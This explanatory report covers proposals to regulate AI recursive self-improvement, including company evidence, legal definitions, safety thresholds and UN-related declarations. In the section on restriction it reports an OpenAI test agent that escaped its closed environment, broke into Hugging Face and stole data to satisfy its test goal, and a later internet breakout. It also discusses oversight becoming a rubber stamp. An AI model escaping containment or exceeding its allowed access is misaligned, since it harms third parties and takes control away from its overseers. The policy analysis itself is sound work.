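# International Regulation of Self-Altering Algorithms and the Role of the United Nations

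## What self-altering algorithms are and why governments consider restricting them

A self-altering algorithm is a computer program that changes its own code, design or parameters (the numbers inside an AI model that training adjusts), or that produces its own replacement. Programs have done some of this for decades, and most of it needs no special rules. Governments have become interested because of one form, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most capable models, reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work of building the next ones, and both asked for laws to address this. By early December 2026 there were several proposals for an international limit, some with a role for the United Nations, but no binding limit was in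 force.

### Four meanings of self-alteration

In the most literal sense, a self-altering algorithm is code that rewrites itself. When Linux starts up, it checks which processor the computer has and overwrites some of its own instructions with versions that suit that processor. Web browsers do something similar, translating the parts of a page's program that run most often into faster machine code while the page is open. These everyday techniques change how a program does its job without changing what the job is.

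Continual learning means updating a system's parameters from new data after people have started using it. A familiar example is an email filter that adjusts its parameters each time someone marks a message as junk. A chatbot that saves a note about a user and reads it back a week later is not an example, because saving the note doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement in early 2026 that its team had used early versions of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones. In such cases, people use one version of a model to help build the next, and the model does not edit itself. The practice is routine inside the leading companies, though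 the public mostly sees only the products.

Fully autonomous RSI would be the same loop with nobody directing it. A model would choose the research questions, train a new model, evaluate it and hand the job over to it, and the new model would then do the same. Nobody has built such a system.

Company announcements tend not to distinguish clearly between automated research and autonomous RSI. The newsletter Turing Post separates the claims by strength. It is easy to show that a model contributed something useful to AI development. It is harder to show that the contribution made the next round of development more effective, and harder still to show that the process can continue without people.

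### How far self-improvement has come

The most detailed public account from inside a company is *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its programming agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

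Code is only part of the work, so Anthropic also measured research. It gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure is a score on one exercise, and it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) wrongly describes it as a speedup of Claude's own code.

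In a different experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

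The models still trail human researchers in judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked various models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This sample favours the models because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

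Anthropic describes three possible outcomes. In the first, which the company thinks unlikely, the trend stalls because more compute and data don't produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI development becomes largely automated, but people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes its evidence points to this outcome. In the third, AI systems become able to build their successors. The supply of compute would then set the pace of development, and people would mostly check and oversee the work.

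OpenAI draws the line in the same place. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in September that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same week, measures the automation already under way. By mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time and does not measure how useful the work was. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.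 It expects to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The agents still need considerable steering. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

The newest figures come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its findings in November 2026. The scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,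 and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Readers have to take much of that on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was more reserved about autonomy than about speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

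### The sceptics' case

Some academics thought Anthropic's June figures showed that AI was a useful tool. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap", and that progress might or might not speed up. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all boarding a "hype train".

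These remarks reflect a suspicion about Anthropic's motives. The company published its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. The suspicion continued after the share sale. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future, and announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay.

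There is also a technical objection, which Anthropic raises against its own argument. If research progress depends mainly on choosing the right problem, automating everything else would produce a capable assistant but no runaway loop. Under Amdahl's law, a related principle in computer science, speeding up one part of a process leaves the whole limited by the parts that haven't sped up. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

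Anthropic replies that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude does well, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that even if no model ever acquires good research taste, each person would direct far more work than before, and the gains would still compound.

METR's study addresses Giansiracusa's point more directly than that reply does, because METR looked at how good the resulting models were, while the June figures mostly counted code and tasks. METR also takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it access and free use of their models. However, its finding mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and the low end of its estimate, 1.1, is close to no acceleration. Sceptics have less reason than they did in June to doubt that AI is speeding up AI research, but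 the evidence on whether the loop can close without people has changed much less.

### The argument for restriction

People who run this research have said publicly that it worries them. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expected the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), and called for "extreme caution". In December, his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid RSI without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The argument behind these statements has three steps, each supported by less evidence than the one before.

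The concern begins with AI development moving faster than people can oversee it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that if a model helps build its successor faster, the successor can start sooner and do more of the next round, and each round leaves less time for checking. There is fair evidence that this has started. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that engineers can turn into "rubber stamps" when they cannot check AI agents' work in time.

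Measurement may be lagging too. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models were speeding up its research enough to reach the threshold it had set for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

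AI can take over some of the checking. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to the company's code, and calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. If such a model writes or checks the training code for the next one, a fault could carry over and grow while people understand it less and less. GPT-5.3-Codex showed that faults could pass this way, but nobody has yet reported one growing from one generation to the next. Anthropic presents this danger as one possibility alongside a better one, in which capable and well-aligned models solve alignment problems that people could not. OpenAI gives that hope as one of its reasons for building automated researchers, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

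The last claim is that people might not be able to regain control once they had lost it. The argument for this rests mostly on reasoning about systems that don't exist. The nearest real event took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in a closed environment. An agent running on them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It did so to satisfy the goal of its test, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the agent stole data and that nobody discovered the breach for several days. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and the UN's scientific panel on AI later devoted a brief to it.

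The agent broke into another company's computers to meet a test goal, which makes the incident a failure of containment and computer security. It was not a case of RSI, because the agent did not retrain itself or build a successor. The incident is evidence that an agent can leave a closed environment and that people may take days to notice. OpenAI regained control. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused training again in September after another agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Nobody can test in advance whether developers could regain control of a far more capable system.

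Governments also have security reasons to consider restrictions. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that self-improving AI could design new biological weapons or break into military networks, and that systems that keep rewriting themselves might become unreadable to people. He presents these as possibilities and cites no experiments. He also claims that development cycles would shrink from months to seconds, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that compute would still limit the speed of development.

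The issue reaches governments because companies are competing. A company that stops alone mostly lets a competitor take the lead, so Anthropic wants any pause to be coordinated and verifiable. Not every government accepts this argument, and President Trump disagreed when Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in September.

### Treaties, soft law and national law

A government that wants limits can choose among rules that differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them.

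A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds, under international law, only those that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. Many treaties let a party withdraw. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. Treaties generally put duties on states, so a treaty on AI would normally bind a company only after its government wrote those duties into domestic law.

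Soft law covers declarations, codes of conduct and technical standards that guide behaviour without legally binding states. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. States can agree on soft law faster than on a treaty, partly because breaking it carries no legal penalty. Its provisions sometimes become binding later, as when two 1966 treaties incorporated much of the 1948 declaration. The voluntary industry standards that OpenAI proposes would also not be legally binding unless a legislature or a contract made them compulsory.

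National law binds people and companies within a state's reach, and courts and regulators can enforce it with fines or orders to stop. Parts of a country can legislate too, as California did with SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models. The European Union is a special case because its regulations apply directly to companies in all its member states. National law is the quickest way for a single government to make a binding rule, but models, research and expertise move across borders, and a training run that one country forbids may be legal in another.

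## How a rule could define the self-improvement it forbids

Any rule against recursive self-improvement has to define it, and the companies concerned don't agree on a definition. Mint, citing the Associated Press, reports that some leading AI companies use the term whenever AI contributes to building a better model, while others reserve it for AI that does this fully autonomously. The broad definition would ban work that the leading companies already do every day, while nobody currently does what the narrow one would ban.

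Drafters have five main ways to define the forbidden act: by its mechanism, by the absence of human approval, by the share of AI research that machines do, by the pace of progress, or by the outcome. Four cases show how the definitions differ:

- A spam filter adjusts its parameters whenever someone marks a message as junk.
- An insulin pump learns from a patient's glucose readings and changes its dosing, within limits that the manufacturer fixed in advance.
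- A coding agent rewrites part of the software that will train a company's next model, and an engineer reads the change and approves it.
- A team of AI agents designs, trains and tests a more capable successor, and nobody directs them.

A rule against recursive self-improvement should forbid the last of these and allow the filter and the pump. The coding agent is more debatable, but forbidding it would outlaw the way Anthropic now writes most of its code, so the table lists it as something a good definition permits.

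| Definition | Spam filter | Insulin pump | Coding agent with human approval | Agents training a successor unaided | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: the system changes its own parameters or code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, because the successor is a separate model | Too much and too little |
| No human approval | Forbidden, unless approving the design is enough | Forbidden, unless approving the design is enough | Allowed | Forbidden, unless approving the project is enough | Too much or too little, depending on what counts as approval |
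| Share: AI does more than, say, 95% of a developer's AI research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but counts towards the total | Forbidden only if the team does nearly all the developer's research | Too little for a small autonomous project, too much for heavy automation under supervision |
| Pace: progress doubles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until progress doubles | Allowed until progress doubles | Too little at first, and too much if people caused the doubling |
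| Outcome: the result is superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until the successor is superintelligent | Too little, until it may be too late |

### Mechanism and approval

One advantage of a rule about mechanism is that an inspector could check it by comparing a system's parameters on two dates. But the rule would forbid the filter and the pump, whose parameters change every day, and allow the agents, which produce a new model without changing their own parameters.

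Drafters could add the words "or any replacement". The rule would then cover the team of agents, but it would also cover the coding agent, whose approved change is part of a replacement too. The word "itself" causes more trouble, because a program trains a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, without a person choosing any of the adjustments. Unless the text distinguishes the model from the program that trains it, banning automatic changes to parameters would ban machine learning.

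Scientists from China and Western countries proposed a different test in March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would prohibit any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The prohibition includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which a rule that defines self-improvement by its mechanism would miss.

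The statement sets out a principle and would need work before it could serve as law. Its wording is that no system should "be able to" do the things it forbids. This limits what a system can do as well as what it does, so a developer could break the rule by owning a model with the ability, even if the developer never let the model use it. The requirement for human "assistance" is useful because a signature alone wouldn't satisfy it, but the statement doesn't specify how much help a person must give.

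It is harder to decide when approval must come. People approve a spam filter's design but not each update. If approving the design is enough, the filter is legal, but a manager could also approve the agents' whole project at the start and let them continue without further approval. If every change needs its own approval, the rule prohibits the agents' unapproved changes and the filter's updates too. Limiting the rule to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, avoids this dilemma for filters and pumps, which regulators can leave to other laws.

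A rule that requires human approval would still have to define what approval means inside a frontier company. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Across more than a billion decisions, automated monitors blocked about one in every 47,000. No staff could read a billion decisions, and a law that demanded it would produce the rubber stamps that Thomas Cao warned about. A workable text would have to name the few decisions that a person must make, such as starting a large training run, changing the tests that a new model must pass, or putting that model to work on its own successor. It would also have to require that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

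### Share and pace

A limit on the share of research done by AI would depend on how that share is measured, though it seems to avoid arguments about what a signature is worth. Claude had written more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. According to the company's index of research automation, which Infobae also describes, Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August and took part in more than 90%. Anthropic would have exceeded a legal limit of 75% if the rule counted merged code or work Claude took part in, but would have been far below it if the rule counted only work Claude led.

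The choice of denominator also matters. If a company has 2,000 human researchers and lets a few agents train a successor unaided on a small part of its data centre, AI's share of the company's research may stay low, and a rule based on that share would miss the project it was meant to forbid.

Share also tells a regulator surprisingly little about speed. Amdahl's law gives the relation:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

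Here f is the share of the work that AI does, and s is how many times faster than people it does that share. Suppose a project would take people 100 days. If AI does 80% of it ten times as fast, people still spend 20 days on their part and AI spends 8 on the rest. The project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI does 95%, the project takes 5 days plus 9.5, or 14.5 days, a speed-up of about 6.9. The extra 15 percentage points nearly double the speed because they cut the human part from 20 days to 5.

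The same formula can also give the share of the work AI must do for research to reach a given pace. AI must do about 56% of the work to double the speed of research if s = 10, about 51% if s = 100, and all of it if s = 2. If AI works only as fast as people do, even complete automation leaves the speed unchanged. So a limit on share could stop an autonomous loop that doesn't speed up research, while a limit on pace would allow it.

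These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The tasks run one after another, and f measures the time people would have needed for AI's share of them.
- AI is equally faster at everything it does, and its work is as good as theirs.
- The human part takes as long as before, and automation creates no new work. In the 80% example, if people also spent 10 days checking what AI had done, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.
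- Nothing else holds up the work. Time spent waiting for a training run to finish belongs in the part that AI hasn't sped up.
- f and s stay fixed. In recursive self-improvement both would rise with each generation, so the formula describes one moment in the loop and can't show whether the loop will run away.

Even an accurate measure of research speed may not show how fast models are improving, since doubling the research need not double the rate of improvement. The two seem to differ widely at Anthropic. Staff using its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while the benchmark scores of the company's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered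 them with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

Governments worry that development could move too fast for people to check, and a limit on pace addresses that worry more directly than a limit on share. But pace has to be measured against a baseline, and METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. A company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips, so regulators applying a rule about self-improvement would have to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR could give only a tentative answer for Anthropic.

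Benchmarks get worse at measuring the best models just when the measurement matters most. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from another METR measure, the length of programming task that a model can complete. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

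### The lawyers' objection to outcomes

Some campaigners would ban the result of self-improvement rather than define the process. Their proposals often describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by outcome can't work, because regulation has to act before the harm occurs. If only the final outcome shows that a system belonged to the forbidden category, nobody can apply the ban until it has failed, and in this case nobody would be left to apply it. The essay accepts that courts live with vague words in ordinary criminal law, but argues that they can do so because a mistake there doesn't end civilisation. Vague words in an AI ban would probably lead to fines after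 the event, which companies could plan around.

One proposal is for lawmakers to attach strict liability to the dangerous stages that come before a catastrophe, as they already do in health and safety law, product liability and export controls. A company would then be liable for being in the forbidden state even if it meant no harm. Nuclear treaties, on this argument, worked because they banned concrete steps toward catastrophe. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, a quantity that seismologists could estimate from far away.

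A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be somewhat easier to apply than a ban on whatever causes extinction, because superintelligence is a level of ability that someone could in principle test for before anything went wrong. But the system has to exist before anyone can test it, and developers can't reliably tell beforehand what a training run will produce. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could have known in advance at what point in training progress its models would acquire their recent abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

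Campaigners can fairly reply that a slogan doesn't have to be as precise as a statute. The American "assault weapons" ban of 1994 had a loose popular name, but its text forbade new magazines that held more than ten rounds. The lawyer's objection rules out putting an outcome in the operative clause of a law, but a treaty could still name superintelligence as the thing to prevent and forbid something measurable that comes earlier, such as training above a compute limit.

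Companies can plan around precise limits, a problem the essay partly acknowledges. For example, a firm allowed to automate up to 95% of its research can pay people to press buttons for the other 5%.

### The thresholds companies already use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each had to choose a definition of self-improvement, because their safety policies include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. All three definitions combine the share of research done by AI with the pace of AI progress, but they give them different weight.

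The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough for "Critical": an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a leap between model generations, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

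At the High level, OpenAI must tighten security so that outsiders can't steal the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company tests its own models, and a group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to apply.

The halt at Critical is the strictest consequence in any of the three policies, but critics doubt that anyone outside the company could tell when it was required. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never explains what a Critical safeguard would be, or what would make a research agent "superhuman" when models already outperform people at some narrow tasks. It also notes that, according to the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.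 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's wording is the most exact. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, a model can meet the threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company can meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

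- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities.
- The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

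Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithms together normally made training nine times as effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers had taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

The July revision considered a case in which AI makes research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. This makes sense for a company watching for runaway progress, but it also means that much of the research could be automated without crossing the threshold. In the same changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven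 difficult to operationalize".

Crossing this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends more for the whole industry, including strong arguments that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal the models and that nobody had trained them, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. It doesn't promise to meet those recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the firm commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals on Anthropic's own published roadmap. The company does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and can't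 make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) more cleanly separates the pace of AI progress from the share of the work that AI does. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every team or just one. The cost condition also differs from Anthropic's, so a model that could replace all the researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

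Google tests for these levels with early-warning evaluations and looks at how much its own research has sped up. It recommends stronger protection against theft at the acceleration level and stronger still at the automation level. A governance body inside the company must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. Google can keep developing the model without a safety case. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

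Anthropic's threshold had its first real test in November 2026. After METR published its findings on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that by her reading the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told American securities regulators it had determined that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A company can accept that distinction in a voluntary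 policy, but if the threshold were law, whether it applied to a single model or to the direction of research would determine whether anyone had broken the law.

### One threshold for every developer

Pachocki has suggested that policies like these may need to become widely mandated standards, perhaps involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules so that they don't compete by weakening them. Google considers its security recommendations effective only if the whole field adopts them. The companies therefore broadly accept the case for common rules, but they differ on how much should be compulsory.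 InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed in September would include common measures of progress towards RSI. Governments would choose whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI ruled out using them as a licensing system.

The existing thresholds would be hard to merge because they differ widely. OpenAI's top level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, Anthropic's requires a doubling, and Google gives no number. If research speed translated directly into progress and AI worked ten times as fast as people, the formula would put Anthropic's threshold at 56% automation and OpenAI's at 89%. Anthropic's recent pace is close to its threshold but far below OpenAI's.

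A common numerical limit would also need a common baseline. If each company measured itself against its own past, a company that had already sped up could go faster than a rival before reaching the limit, and a new company would have no past to measure against.

The confidence interval around METR's estimate for Anthropic extends well below a doubling and well above it. If the legal limit were 2, whichever side had to prove its case, the regulator or the company, would probably lose. Whoever drafts the rule would therefore in effect decide the case by choosing who carries the burden of proof. Much of the evidence behind METR's estimate also remains secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up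 could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means that a common pace limit would need inspectors with access to the unpublished evidence.

In November Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Nobody would need to measure automation, because the limit would apply regardless of how much of the work AI had done.

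This meets the lawyer's demand for something concrete that comes before the harm, but perplexity has large gaps as a single test. Pachocki acknowledges that scores depend on the text used, and OpenAI's come from its internal code, which rivals don't have. Perplexity also doesn't register the gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

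Governments could also attach duties to events that are easier to observe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now keeps each new model that advances the frontier out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. An auditor could check the 14-day wait in the company's logs without estimating how fast AI was progressing, though someone would still have to decide what counts as safety work.

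On the four test cases, the approval rule works best as the prohibition, provided that it covers only frontier models and names the decisions people must make. Pace and share are too uncertain to determine alone whether a company has broken the law, but they could trigger a duty to report and let inspectors in. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

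Governments would still have to agree on what a company must do when its model reaches the threshold. Under current company policies, similar findings would require OpenAI to halt development, Anthropic to pursue its roadmap and Google to write a safety case before using the model for high-risk work. A common threshold that left these requirements unchanged would place the heaviest burden on the company with the strictest policy and give the others a reason not to copy it.

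## Declarations and red lines

Governments can announce a common limit long before they agree on the details of a law. In a non-binding declaration, governments, companies or individuals state a limit, hoping that others will join and that lawmakers will later copy the wording. Campaigners often call such a limit a red line, meaning that nobody should cross it whatever the benefit.

Between September 2025 and November 2026, campaigners, governments and AI companies issued five prominent declarations on advanced AI. In one, civil society groups asked outright for a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In another, which more than 30 countries have signed, political leaders did not mention it.

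### How a declaration becomes law

In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all countries not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The resolution wasn't binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries able to do so, had both said they didn't intend to. Just over three years later, the Outer Space Treaty made the same limit legally binding. Like a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, it forbade something nobody had yet done. But the treaty was much easier to agree on, because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon in orbit was and both countries wanted the rule.

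A treaty is the most formal way to make a declaration binding. Diplomats reuse its wording, define the terms and add a way to check compliance, and each government then ratifies the result. A legislature can act sooner on its own. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to publish and follow safety policies of this kind, though each company still chooses its own thresholds. Governments can also write a declaration's terms into their contracts for buying AI, or make them a condition for selling it in their country.

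A rule can become binding without any new text, as customary international law, if countries consistently follow it because they believe the law requires them to. This would be a poor way to regulate self-improvement, because it depends on visible behaviour and companies automate their research in private.

Many declarations never become binding law. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, cites the UN's declaration on human cloning as a precedent, but that declaration was adopted only after talks on a treaty failed. France and Germany proposed a treaty banning the cloning of people in 2001. Hardly any government defended the practice, but the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain allowed. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain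 went on permitting the research. Self-improving AI could divide governments in the same way. They might all oppose self-improvement without human control and still disagree about the automated research that companies already do.

Important governments may also refuse to sign. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

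### What campaigners ask for

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urge governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) names three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

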